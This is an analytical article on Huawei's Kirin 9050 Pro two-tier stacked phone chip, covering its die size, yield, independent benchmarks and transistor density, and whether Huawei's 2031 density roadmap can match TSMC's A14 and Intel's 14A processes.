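The research outfit Kurnal Insights published photographs of the chip's two dies on 30 September. Each measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm². IT之家 compared this with the Kirin 9030S, which measures 122 mm², but the Kirin 9030 Pro is larger, at about 140 mm².

The photographs show that the chip's area shrank by only 14%, from 140 mm² to 120.65 mm². 羊城晚报, 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026) and TechSoda all mistakenly applied the 37.5% reduction in the July data to the whole chip. That figure probably applies only to the processor core, because dividing the core's relative power by the relative area it implies (0.59 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 0.944) gives the 5.6% drop in power per area that Huawei reported.

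An analyst cited by IT之家, who posts as @Taog_1575, suggested that each die should have a better yield than the larger Kirin 9030 Pro, but that the finished chip's yield might still be low, judging by Huawei's use of it only in expensive phones. A low yield is also consistent with the arithmetic. If 70% of 137 mm² chips worked, as Epoch AI assumed for an earlier Kirin, then 73% of these dies would work. Huawei bonds whole wafers and cannot sort the dies first, so only 53% of the stacks would have two good dies (0.73 × 0.73).

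The actual yield could be higher, because SMIC has more experience with its older process and memory usually includes spare rows that can replace faulty ones. He's claim of a yield close to 100% is hard to reconcile with either estimate unless it refers only to the bonding step. Richard Yu attributes the limited supply to a shortage of manufacturing capacity, which is compatible with both high and low yields.

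### How much logic Huawei stacked

According to Bùi's account of Geekerwan's teardown, the lower die has SRAM, cache, input and output circuits, and the circuits that generate clock signals. The processor cores, GPU, NPU, image processor and modem are among the blocks that extend across both dies.

The caches beneath the largest core are its level 1 and level 2 caches, which are part of the core itself. A core uses them constantly, so shortening the path to them can save more time than moving a large shared cache, which is what AMD does with V-Cache.

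This evidence doesn't show how much logic the chip stacks, which was Downing's question. He wrote in May that Huawei distributes the logic gates of a critical path across the two tiers. Photographs of whole dies cannot confirm this, because they show where a cache or a core is but not which path each gate belongs to.

The number of joints offers indirect support. Huawei counts more than 5 million working signal connections between the tiers. A link between a core and its cache typically needs thousands of wires, so even several dozen such links would use only a small fraction of those connections. Either Huawei split circuits much more finely than the photographs suggest, or it uses several joints for each signal. But the 5 million figure comes from Huawei, and Geekerwan's published count covers only the TSVs.

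### One process or two

In the July paper, He says both phone chips come from the same process node. If the lower die comes from the older N+2, as Bùi and @Taog_1575 believe, only half of the new chip's silicon comes from the process used for the Kirin 9030 Pro.

This attribution is unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is still weak. @Taog_1575 worked from the photographs, and neither account gives the gate pitch or cell height of either die. Researchers normally identify a process from these dimensions, and measuring them requires an electron microscope.

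Using N+2 would make "fixed device node" inaccurate, but would not mean Huawei had hidden a more advanced process. The May paper mentions that LogicFolding can join wafers from "distinct nodes". The power results would also be somewhat more impressive if the lower die was made on an older process.

The problem is more serious for density. He's formula uses one gate pitch and one cell height, but a chip made with two processes has two of each. Huawei has not explained which parts of the chip its figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre covers. The figure might describe only the folded processor core, whose area probably shrank by a similar proportion.

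### Independent speed tests

Geekerwan tested the chip in the Mate XT 2, Huawei's folding phone, with Geekbench 7. This program measures how fast a chip completes a set of common tasks, first on one core and then on all of them. 快科技 published the scores on 14 September:

| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
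| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

With all cores working, the Kirin 9050 Pro beats the leading chips of 2023 and comes close to MediaTek's from 2024. On one core, it is slower than all of them. Jin (2026) announced in the headline of *Недооценённый прорыв* that Huawei's chip had overtaken Apple's A17 Pro in Geekbench. In Geekerwan's results, the Kirin leads the A17 Pro by 5% on all cores but trails it by a third on a single core.

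The scores probably understate the chip's performance. Geekbench 7 did not yet properly support Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, so the large and mid-sized cores ran below their top speeds during the test. The thin folding phone also limits cooling. According to 快科技, the chip's true performance is about 10–15% higher. That would raise the single-core score to between 1,994 and 2,085, just above the Snapdragon but still far below both Apple chips.

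Larger corrections are doubtful. The same article cites multi-core performance losses of 15–35%, based on data from another app. A 35% loss would put the true multi-core score at about 12,550, well above that of Apple's A19 Pro. That is hard to believe, because the chip is much slower than the A19 Pro on a single core.

At the launch, Huawei claimed bigger gains than Geekerwan measured. According to TechNode, Huawei said that peak single-core performance had risen by 24% and multi-core performance by 52% over the previous generation. Geekerwan measured gains of 14% and 20% over the Kirin 9030 Pro. If the correction of 10–15% applies only to the new chip, Geekerwan's gains become 25–31% and 32–38%. The single-core claim is then believable, and it also agrees with the estimate from He's own data. The multi-core claim still looks too high, unless Huawei was comparing the chip with an older one.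 TechNode does not name the earlier chip, and Huawei's figures for whole phones vary by model, with 42% for the Mate XT 2 and 31% for the Mate 90 Pro Max, each against its predecessor.

The choice of comparison also explains the contradictory headlines about the Mate 90 Pro Max. *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max* (Amprazis, 2026) reported an enormous increase in the phone's first Geekbench results, while DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max’in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı* put its chip several generations behind rivals. The chip is much faster than Huawei's previous one but much slower than Apple's best.

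### Independent power and AI tests

Geekerwan's power measurements are the strongest outside support for Huawei's claims. At the same clock frequency, the new chip's CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's. Huawei's 41% figure comes from a test in which the new core ran at a 9% lower clock. Adjusting for the clock alone gives a saving of about 35% (0.59 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.65), and the slightly higher voltage needed at the higher clock would reduce that a little. The two results therefore agree well, although Huawei tested one core and Geekerwan reported on the whole CPU.

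With several cores running, the chip was nearly as efficient as the Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes with a 3nm process, a considerable achievement for 7nm-class silicon. According to the article, little of this came from the design of the cores, which had not changed much. But the results don't show how much came from shorter wires and how much from larger caches or lower voltages.

In games, the chip held the full frame rate about as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and used less power. That is good for a phone's owner, but it doesn't show that the two GPUs are equally powerful. Many games cap the frame rate, and two chips that both reach the cap can differ greatly in how fast they could run without it.

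The NPU reached 67.7 TOPS, which is 97% of Huawei's stated maximum of 70 and 2.3 times the Kirin 9030 Pro's 29. Geekerwan also ran an AI model with 30 billion parameters on the phone. It needs less computing power because it uses only some of its parameters for each word. The test confirms that Huawei made the NPU much faster, though most of the speedup comes from the additional silicon.

### The gap to Apple

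The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that the new chip has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in mobile chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家. Geekerwan's multi-core results fit this estimate, since the Kirin 9050 Pro slightly outperforms an Apple chip that came out three years earlier.

The gap is wider in single-core speed, which matters for tasks such as opening an app or loading a web page. In Ahmad and Wagner's data, the large core of Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's in whole-number calculations. If the new core is 24% faster than its predecessor, the M1's is still about 27% faster (1.57 ÷ 1.24). By that measure Huawei trails Apple by around six years, although part of the difference comes from Apple's core design rather than manufacturing.

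Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but listed yield and heat as problems Huawei still has to solve in mass production. Speed tests on a few phones provide little evidence about either problem.

### The density figure

By early December 2026, no outside laboratory appeared to have published a measurement to check the 238 MTr/mm² figure. SemiAnalysis's June measurements, summarised in 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), are for the planar Kirin 9030. TechInsights published Hutcheson's opinion of the stacking plan, also in June, before the stacked chip was on sale. Neither firm seems to have released dimensions for the Kirin 9050 Pro.

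The available measurements cannot establish the chip's transistor density. Kurnal's photographs show the chip's area but not its transistor count, and Geekerwan's TSV count covers only one source of lost space. Benchmarks cannot establish density either, because a chip can become faster or more efficient without becoming denser.

Memory complicates any check of Huawei's figure, though it would not necessarily lower the result. SemiAnalysis found eight-transistor memory cells on N+3 that each occupy 0.0463 square micrometres. SRAM shrank by about 19% between N+2 and N+3, so the same cell on N+2 would have a density of about 140 MTr/mm², slightly more than the 126 that Huawei's formula gives for N+2 logic. Including the area of the circuits that read and write the cells would lower the 140. Huawei's figure could therefore be close to the real number of transistors above each square millimetre,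 even if the formula printed beside it does not apply to half of the silicon.

To test it, a laboratory would have to measure the gate pitch and cell height on both dies, find out how much of each die is logic and how much is memory, and subtract the area lost to TSVs. The pitch and height measurements would also settle whether SMIC made the lower die on N+2.

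## What reaching the 2031 figure would take

Huawei has to raise the density of its phone chips from 238 to more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) of footprint. That is a factor of 1.68, which averages about 11% a year over five years. Huawei instead plans to increase density by about 5% a year until 2030 and then by 37% in a single year.

### The roadmap to 2031

The yearly figures appear in King of Computer Media's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site. The 1.5μm in the headline is the bond pitch, not a process node, but the article's density figures agree with other reports. Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's roadmap at 215 MTr/mm² for 2030 and 295 for 2031 in the Bohr metric, and the site's numbers convert to the same values. Caixin reports an 80% improvement by 2029, which fits a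 rise from the planar chip's 155 to 277.

| Year | Huawei's density figure | Converted to the Bohr metric | Clock of the fastest core (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 3.1 |
| 2027 | 252 | 186 | 3.39 |
| 2028 | 266 | 196 | 3.71 |
| 2029 | 277 | 204 | 4.0 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 4.3 |
| 2031 | 400+ | 295+ | 5.0 |

Two thirds of the planned density increase comes in the last year. Clock speed also rises by 16% that year, after yearly gains of less than 10%. Huawei therefore seems to expect a new technology in 2031. However, the 2031 density figure, 400, is the only round number in the list, so it may be more of a goal than a calculated estimate.

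The 2031 date is less firm than it appears in the press release. He's May paper also gives a longer period, 2026 to 2035, which the July version repeats, according to TrendForce. At the pace planned for 2026 to 2030, density would not reach 400 until about 2036, so reaching it by 2031 depends entirely on the jump planned after 2030.

Ahmad and Wagner see three possible explanations for the jump: a third tier, some use of EUV, or much denser planar layers made with DUV.

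### Denser layers without EUV

To see how far DUV could go, Ahmad and Wagner worked out two hypothetical successors to SMIC's N+3 process. SMIC has announced neither.

The first, N+4, has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, compared with 57 and 228 nm on N+3. Most of the density gain comes from shorter cells. Each cell would have room for four of the process's finest wires between the power wires at its top and bottom, down from five on N+3. SMIC would also have to halve the insulating gap between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel and TSMC have done on newer processes. The gate pitch is less of an obstacle, since Intel reached a similar one without EUV.

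Shorter cells also leave less room for the wires above them. The pitch of the M2 wires, which connect cells, would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm. This is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC would need quadruple patterning there too. The M1 layer would probably also need it, unless SMIC spaced those wires further apart and accepted less freedom in the layout. Up to three wiring layers could then require quadruple patterning, compared with one on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but expect the whole step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3, and probably slower.

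N+5 would move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front, so cells could shrink to 170 nm and the finest wires would still be slightly easier to print. The gate pitch would barely change, at 53 nm. But the factory would have to thin the wafer, align new patterns on the back with transistors on the front, expose the contacts and add wiring there. N+5 would be about as dense as the faster, larger cells of Intel's 18A process, but much more expensive to make.

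Huawei's formula gives N+4 a density of 187 MTr/mm² and N+5 a density of 222. Each generation adds about 20%, so planar shrinking could explain a 37% increase in density only if SMIC completed nearly two generations in one year. The previous generation took about two years, judging by Huawei's phones.

### Which combinations reach 400

The next table combines these processes with different numbers of tiers. It is a rough calculation, not a Huawei or SemiAnalysis forecast. It assumes that each additional tier adds 53.5% of a planar chip's density, as the second tier does in Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9050 Pro.

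| MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula | N+3 | N+4 | N+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | 155 | 187 | 222 |
| Two tiers | 238 | 287 | 341 |
| Three tiers | 321 | 387 | 460 |
| Four tiers | 404 | 487 | 579 |

Under this assumption, no two-tier chip reaches 400. Three tiers of N+4 come close, and three tiers of N+5 or four of N+3 reach it.

The assumption is probably too cautious, because Huawei folded only parts of its first stacked chip and may have used an older process for the lower tier. If each additional tier added 80%, three tiers of N+3 would reach 403 without a finer process, and two tiers of N+5 would reach 400. Two tiers of N+3 or N+4 would total only 310 or 374, short of the 2031 figure, even if stacking wasted no space.

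The 292 MTr/mm² planned for 2030 does not require a third tier. Two tiers of N+4 would give 287 at today's gain from a second tier, and two tiers of N+3 would reach 292 if the second added 88% to the density of the first. Reaching 400 would then take another 108 MTr/mm², or 70% of the density of one N+3 layer.

A third tier is therefore the most likely explanation for the jump in 2031, and it fits He's plan for taller stacks. The larger rise in clock speed is harder to explain this way, because another tier shortens some wires but does not make transistors switch faster.

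### Attaching a third tier

The third tier is harder to connect than the second. Huawei bonds the first two wafers front to front, so a third has to attach to the back of one of them. Signals to and from the third tier must then pass through the middle tier's silicon in through-silicon vias (TSVs).

At a pitch of 6 µm, roughly the one He gives, a grid has about 28,000 TSVs per square millimetre, a sixteenth of the number of joints. If each TSV is 1.5 µm wide and needs another 1.5 µm of clear space on every side, a full grid would also take up 56% of the middle tier.

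Until TSVs shrink considerably, engineers will have to divide the chip where few signals cross. The obvious choice is to add a third tier of cache. Cache like the Kirin 9030 Pro's would supply the missing 108 MTr/mm² if it filled about two thirds of that tier. Huawei could then reach its density target without folding logic across all three tiers, but it would gain less speed than with folding.

The bonding process has to improve too. Bonding a third wafer heats the two already joined. He expects bonding at lower temperatures to relax this limit. Wafers must also line up more precisely as the joints get closer together. Huawei now allows up to 0.5 µm of misalignment, a third of the bond pitch. At the planned pitch of 720 nm, the same proportion would allow only 240 nm. Thin wafers also bend easily. TrendForce, citing the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily, lists bond pitch, warped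 wafers, alignment and design software as problems that need another three to five years of work, which means 2029 to 2031 counting from September 2026.

### Heat

In the abstract of her September paper, He calls heat the "sharpest concern" about folded chips. Heat from one tier has to pass through the others to escape. If a stack is cooled from one side and each tier produces the same amount of heat, the joint in a two-tier stack carries the heat of one tier. With three tiers, one joint carries the heat of two tiers and the other carries the heat of one, so the temperature difference between the hottest and coolest tiers triples.

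In a phone, this difference is probably small, because most of the resistance to heat flow lies between the chip and the surrounding air. Total power and hot spots matter more. Thin silicon spreads heat sideways poorly, so a busy circuit can overheat even when the chip as a whole stays within its limit.

Huawei replies that folded circuits produce less heat because signals travel shorter distances. Outside tests support this for the two-tier chip at moderate speeds. In the keynote, He also mentioned better thermal materials between layers and advanced cooling, according to Silicon Semiconductor.

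But the roadmap uses the saved time for higher clock speeds, which produce more heat. From 2026 to 2031, density rises by a factor of 1.68 and the fastest core's clock speed by a factor of 1.61. If voltage and energy per transistor stayed the same, a fully active core would produce 2.7 times as much heat per square millimetre of footprint. He expects the efficiency of Kirin chips in typical use to more than double in three to five years. Even if the energy per operation halved, the core would still produce about 35% more heat in the same area than in 2026.

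Huawei can avoid some of this heat by running the core at 5 GHz only for short bursts, or by filling the extra tier with cache, which produces less heat than logic. It could still reach the density target with either approach, but less of the chip could work at full speed for long.

### Yield

Each additional tier lowers the yield, because Huawei cannot discard faulty dies before bonding. Under Epoch AI's assumption about SMIC's phone chips, the yield would fall from 53% for two tiers to 39% for three and 28% for four, not counting any losses from bonding.

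He has said the stacked chip's yield is already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin's AI-generated summary of its report. This is possible but difficult, because the new chip has 72% more silicon. Matching the predecessor's yield would require 42% fewer harmful defects per square millimetre.

A third tier of the same size would bring the total to 362 mm². SMIC would have to cut defects by another third to keep the same yield. Huawei relies on spare parts to offset defects. Spares work well for TSVs and memory, which consist of many identical parts. Logic is harder to repair because most logic circuits do a particular job, although a company can sell a chip with one faulty core switched off.

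Lower yields also use up factory capacity. On Epoch AI's assumption, ten million planar chips would take about 32,000 wafers, compared with about 71,000 for the same number of two-tier chips and 147,000 for three-tier chips. Better yields would lower these numbers, but even with no defects, three-tier chips would need 50% more wafers than two-tier chips.

### Variation between wafers

Differences between the bonded wafers disturb the clock signal and also reduce what He calls "hold-time margins".

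A hold-time failure happens when a signal arrives too early. A flip-flop needs a moment to store its current value, and a new signal arriving in that moment can corrupt it. Lowering the clock speed helps with late signals but not early ones, so a chip with this failure may be useless at any speed. The risk grows when a fast wafer sends signals to a slow one.

Engineers therefore have to check different combinations of wafers. If each wafer can be slow, typical or fast, two tiers give nine combinations and three give 27. Engineers can add delays to signals that might arrive early, but this takes up space and uses power, which offsets some of the gain from folding.

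Besides redundancy, He proposes design checks that account for the variation and circuits that adjust themselves after manufacture. Huawei already adjusts clock signals on finished chips. A factory could also measure its wafers and pair those with similar speeds, though it is harder to find three that match well.

Samsung's experimental stacked transistors avoid mismatched wafers because both types of transistor are on the same wafer, one directly above the other, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026年度 VLSI技术与电路研讨会的技术要点* (2026). But their 42 nm gate pitch requires much finer patterns than N+3, so they are a poor substitute for Huawei's method.

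### Design tools

Conventional design tools place and connect cells on one surface. According to He, full folding requires them to treat all the tiers as a single design, choose a tier for each cell and calculate the timing of paths that cross between wafers. They must also account for the space around TSVs, the delay of the vertical connections and the differences between wafers. Moving a cell to another tier may shorten one wire but lengthen another and put two hot circuits on top of each other.

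He Tingbo called such a toolchain "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". Huawei has preliminary internal tools, and in May she promised to publish the methods within months. The first stacked chip shows that the tools can handle selected paths, but not that they can divide a whole processor cell by cell.

The US trade blacklist prevents Huawei from buying the leading American chip design tools from Synopsys and Cadence. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but they do not consider it a replacement for a full American toolset. The trade restrictions may matter somewhat less here than in lithography, because existing tools were not built for this kind of folding, but Synopsys and Cadence still have a large advantage in the ordinary design steps that every chip needs.

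### Cost per transistor

Sohail reports in *Huawei Adopts “LogicFolding Design” Technology For Its Future Kirin Chipsets* that Huawei says LogicFolding will cut costs by 30%. The article gives no baseline for that figure. Sohail expects some savings but notes that DUV multi-patterning is expensive.

The claim is hard to believe if it means that each transistor costs 30% less than on the planar chip. The stacked chip has 23% fewer transistors per square millimetre of silicon, so to reach that, Huawei would have to cut the cost of processing a square millimetre by 46%. If the upper wafer costs as much as before and yields are equal, the lower wafer, bonding and thinning together could cost only about 7% of what an N+3 wafer costs.

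Huawei was more likely comparing the cost of stacking with the cost of reaching the same density through finer patterning. Quadruple patterning in two more layers could well cost more than bonding a second wafer, especially if that wafer uses an older process.

Stacking more tiers would make Huawei's chips denser without making their transistors cheaper. A three-tier chip with 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint would have 133 million per square millimetre of silicon, still fewer than the planar chip of 2025. Such chips can work in an expensive phone, where buyers pay for the whole device, but the transistor cost is a bigger problem in cheap phones.

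### Chinese lithography machines

With EUV, SMIC could print N+3's finest wires in one exposure, which would save steps and probably improve yield. SMIC could also make denser layers, but the gain would be limited because gate pitch has a practical lower limit of about 48 nm. With two tiers at today's gain and that gate pitch, reaching a density of 400 would require a cell height of about 160 nm, slightly below the 170 nm of the hypothetical N+5.

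China does not have a usable EUV machine yet. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes an EUV prototype that had not produced any chips by August. Chip Lessons (2026), citing Reuters, gives 2028 as the target for a system ready for commercial use and calls that target highly uncertain.

In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of one important part of an EUV machine, the light source. The prototype produced 15 watts, and the company said 90% of it came from Chinese suppliers. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it was three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Sources in commercial machines produce several hundred watts. An exposure that takes one second at 500 watts would take more than half a minute with the prototype.

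If the light source takes three to five years, it would be ready between late 2029 and late 2031. An EUV machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors, precise stages to move the wafer and a vacuum system, and SMIC would then have to develop a manufacturing process that uses it. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, 13 years before high-volume production began. Chinese engineers can learn from ASML's solutions and may be faster, but any jump in transistor density in phones on sale in 2031 is unlikely to come from EUV.

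Chinese DUV machines matter more for the plan, because every additional tier needs more patterned wafers. In July, Li reported that China had begun making immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer, for limited commercial use (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). China makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James. Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their machines. But the leading model depends on lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). SMIC will therefore depend mainly on its existing ASML machines for several years.

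### The next Kirin chips

Huawei already has working samples of the Kirin 2027, the successor to the Kirin 9050 Pro. In May, He listed its fastest core at 3.39 GHz and its status as "silicon". The test chips have a finer bond pitch of 1 µm and more than 100 million joints, twice as many as the present chip, according to TrendForce. Huawei plans to exceed 200 million joints when it reduces the pitch to 720 nm. Both counts match a full grid of joints on a chip of just over 100 mm², so Huawei does not seem to expect the chip's footprint to shrink much.

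The finer joints should let engineers fold more of each circuit and waste less wiring. They add little density by themselves, which may be why Huawei plans an increase of only 6% in 2027. The next chip will show whether Huawei can improve its bonding each year, but probably not whether it can add a third tier.

In July, Huawei had finished the basic architecture of the Kirin 2028 and 2029 and was still checking the designs before sending them to the factory, according to TechSoda. Ahmad and Wagner treat the later clock speeds as targets and note that Huawei had not disclosed how much power its 3.39 GHz test core used.

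These dates leave Huawei less time than the roadmap suggests. Huawei had Kirin 2027 silicon more than a year before the chip's likely launch. On the same schedule, it would need samples of its 2031 chip by about the middle of 2030. A working three-tier test chip by then would be strong evidence that Huawei can reach the target. If the design still has only two tiers, 400 would be very hard to reach.

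### AI chips come later

Huawei's statement about 2031 refers to its "high-end chips", but the yearly density figures are for phone chips. The Ascend AI processors will not use LogicFolding until the Ascend 990, which He expects around 2030 (Caixin gives 2030 or 2031). Until then, Huawei plans to place several dies side by side in one package and use coarser forms of stacking.

Yield is one likely reason for the wait. If 35% of the Ascend 950's large dies work, as Epoch AI's assumption implies, only about 12% of two-tier stacks would have two good dies. Heat is another likely reason, because AI chips run near full power for hours rather than in short bursts that give them time to cool.

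He Tingbo gives a different reason for eventually folding them. A chip's computing capacity grows with its area, but memory, power and data connections usually enter along its edges. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area but only doubles the total edge length. Stacking logic alone would make the shortage of connections worse, because it puts more computing capacity behind the same edges. She proposes bringing memory, power and optical connections in through the top and bottom surfaces, which also grow with area. Huawei therefore has to develop several new technologies together for the Ascend 990, whereas a phone chip can gain from folding alone.

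Server processors that use LogicFolding may come sooner. According to Caixin, Huawei has already applied it to the Kunpeng 950, with a projected density of 130 MTr/mm², 33% higher than before. That is little more than half the phone chip's density of 238 MTr/mm², so even if a Kirin reaches 400 in 2031, Huawei's server and AI chips may not.

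## How the target compares with TSMC's and Intel's plans

TSMC and Intel both plan to mass-produce 1.4nm-class chips in 2028, three years before Huawei's target date. Both use EUV machines and expect to reach that class with a single layer of transistors.

### TSMC's A14 and its successors

TSMC announced A14 in April 2025 as the successor to N2, its 2nm process. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that A14 was on schedule, according to a transcript in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC will start risk production, the first runs on a process not yet fully qualified, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Wei also said that more customers were involved in developing A14 than in N2 at the same stage. By July, transistors in TSMC's test products had reached almost 90% of their performance target, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026).

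A14's density gain depends on which circuits TSMC counts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists a gain of 23% for logic and 20% for a typical chip, which TSMC defines as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue. TrendForce's report from July gives "nearly 20%" for logic, which may be the typical-chip figure, mislabelled.

Two variants of A14 will follow in 2029. A13 shrinks A14's dimensions by about 3%, which saves 6% of the area, and A12 supplies power through the back of the chip, according to TSMC (2026). A14 and A13 will still supply power through the front. TSMC intends A12 for AI and other high-performance processors.

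None of these processes needs High-NA EUV, which uses newer machines with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. The higher aperture lowers the theoretical limit for one exposure from about 20 nm to 12 nm, but TSMC's Kevin Zhang called the machines "very, very expensive". TSMC will start using them in 2030, probably for A10 or A11, according to the headline of *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* (Tom's Hardware). *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Derek Huang, 2026) adds that TSMC wants a pilot line for larger masks by 2031. TSMC will therefore probably be making chips a generation beyond A14 when Huawei's target falls due.

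A16, a 2nm-generation process that delivers power through the back of the chip, has slipped from 2026 to 2027, the one recent delay on TSMC's roadmap. Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 and that the later date reflected customers' product schedules.

### Intel's 14A

In 2025, Intel warned that it could abandon 14A, its 1.4nm process, unless it found a major outside customer (TrendForce, 2026). But in July 2026 it committed to high-volume production in 2028 (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). Its previous target was 2029, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028*.

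Intel has since met its next milestone, releasing version 0.9 of the design kit in October. The kit contains the rules and models that engineers need to lay out chips for a process, and Intel had checked these against test chips, according to Killian's *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (2026). Version 1.0 should follow soon, and Tesla has confirmed that its Terafab chip project will use 14A, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026).

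The table compares the two processes with their predecessors. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, listed density among 14A's strengths in July but gave no number, so the table shows the density gain Intel promised when it presented the process in April 2025.

| | TSMC A14 | Intel 14A |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | N2 | 18A |
| Logic density | +20–23% | About +30% |
| Speed at the same power | +10–15% | +15–20% |
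| Power at the same speed | −25–30% | −25–35% |
| Lithography | EUV | EUV, including High-NA |
| Power supply | Front | Back |
| Risk production | 2027 | Second half of 2027, for Intel's own chips |
| Volume production | 2028 | 2028 |

Samsung has moved its 1.4nm process to 2029, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

### Density on one scale

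Published densities for a single process can differ by more than a third, as they do for Intel's 18A. Its high-density cells, which are smaller but slower than its high-performance cells, have a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm. Huawei's formula gives these cells a density of 250 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). On the Bohr metric, Ahmad and Wagner found N+3 to be 38% less dense than the same 18A cells, which implies about 183 MTr/mm² for 18A. TechInsights' widely quoted estimate from early 2025 was 238 MTr/mm², so TechInsights must have used different weights or cell sizes from SemiAnalysis.

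Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9050 Pro is also 238, but the two chips are not equally dense. The Kirin's figure converts to about 175 in the Bohr metric, so even Huawei's two tiers together are slightly less dense than one layer of Intel's high-density cells.

The density of TSMC's N2 has to be estimated, because Ahmad and Wagner's text gives no separate figure for it, only 460.2 MTr/mm² for AMD's MI450X, which has both N2 and N3P dies. If that figure is the sum of the two processes' densities, and N2 is 10–15% denser than N3P, as TSMC's advertised gains suggest, N2 has a density of 241–246 MTr/mm². TechInsights' estimates lead to almost the same result. They put N2 at 313 MTr/mm², 1.32 times as dense as 18A, and applying that ratio to the 183 MTr/mm² figure for 18A gives 241.

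With a gain of 20–23%, A14 would then reach 289–303 MTr/mm². Huawei's projection for 2031, converted to the same metric, is 295.

| MTr/mm² of footprint | Volume production | Layers | Bohr metric | Huawei's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 1 | 113 | 154 |
| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 2 | about 175 | 238 |
| Intel 18A, high-density cells | 2025 | 1 | about 183 | 250 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 1 | 241–246 | 327–334 |
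| Intel 14A | 2028 | 1 | about 238 | about 325 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 1 | 289–303 | 392–411 |
| Huawei's projection | 2031 | probably 3 | more than 295 | more than 400 |

Huawei may well have based the 1.4nm label on TSMC's A14, which by Huawei's formula has a density of roughly 400 MTr/mm², the round number in He's paper. If so, Huawei counted A14's transistors in the same way as its own, and the label does not depend on whether its formula or the Bohr metric is used, as long as the same one is applied to both companies.

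Intel's 14A would be a slightly easier target. If the 30% gain applies to its densest cells, they will reach about 238 on the Bohr metric, and Huawei's projection would be 24% higher. The gain may not apply equally to every type of cell, so this estimate is less certain than the one for A14.

Huawei probably needs three tiers of transistors to match the density TSMC gets from one. Each tier would have about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, a third of the density of TSMC's A14 process. TSMC will also have a denser process by 2031. A13's smaller area alone would raise the density to between 306 and 321 million transistors per square millimetre in 2029.

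### Counting everyone's tiers

The comparison so far includes Huawei's stacked layers but only one layer of the chips designed by TSMC's customers. AMD's MI450X is 56% denser than Huawei's projection for 2031 if both of its dies are counted.

AMD and Huawei stack different things, which matters for speed but not for density, because a count per footprint is the same whichever circuits the transistors belong to. AMD stacks complete dies. In its earlier MI350X, the lower dies hold cache, input and output circuits and the network that connects the parts of the chip, while the upper dies hold the calculation units. Huawei's LogicFolding can also split a single block of logic between dies. In practice, the two designs are more similar than their descriptions suggest, because the Kirin 9050 Pro's lower die is also mostly cache.

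A better objection is that 460 is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that both dies consist entirely of tightly packed logic and that stacking takes up no space. Huawei's 238 is already about 23% below the sum of two full N+3 tiers. Reducing AMD's figure by the same share gives 353 MTr/mm², still 20% more than Huawei's converted target of 295. The MI450X would reach 295 even if its lower die contributed only about a quarter of its theoretical density.

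AMD's chip means that stacked silicon with a density of 295 will not be new in 2031. But it is also a large server processor with far better cooling than a phone, so it does not show that a phone chip could be this dense in 2026.

TSMC plans to start offering one A14 die stacked on another in 2029. Two full layers would have a combined density of about 580–600 MTr/mm² on the Bohr metric, or roughly 450 with the same 23% reduction. That would be one and a half times Huawei's target, two years earlier and with one fewer tier.

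### Huawei's lead in bonding

Huawei is ahead of both companies in how closely it can space the joints between dies. gentic.news (2026), reporting an analysis by SemiAnalysis, gives these bond pitches:

| | Bond pitch in 2026 | Joints per mm² | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei LogicFolding | 1.5 µm | 444,000 | 1 µm in 2027 |
| TSMC SoIC | 6 µm | 28,000 | 4.5 µm for products in 2030 |
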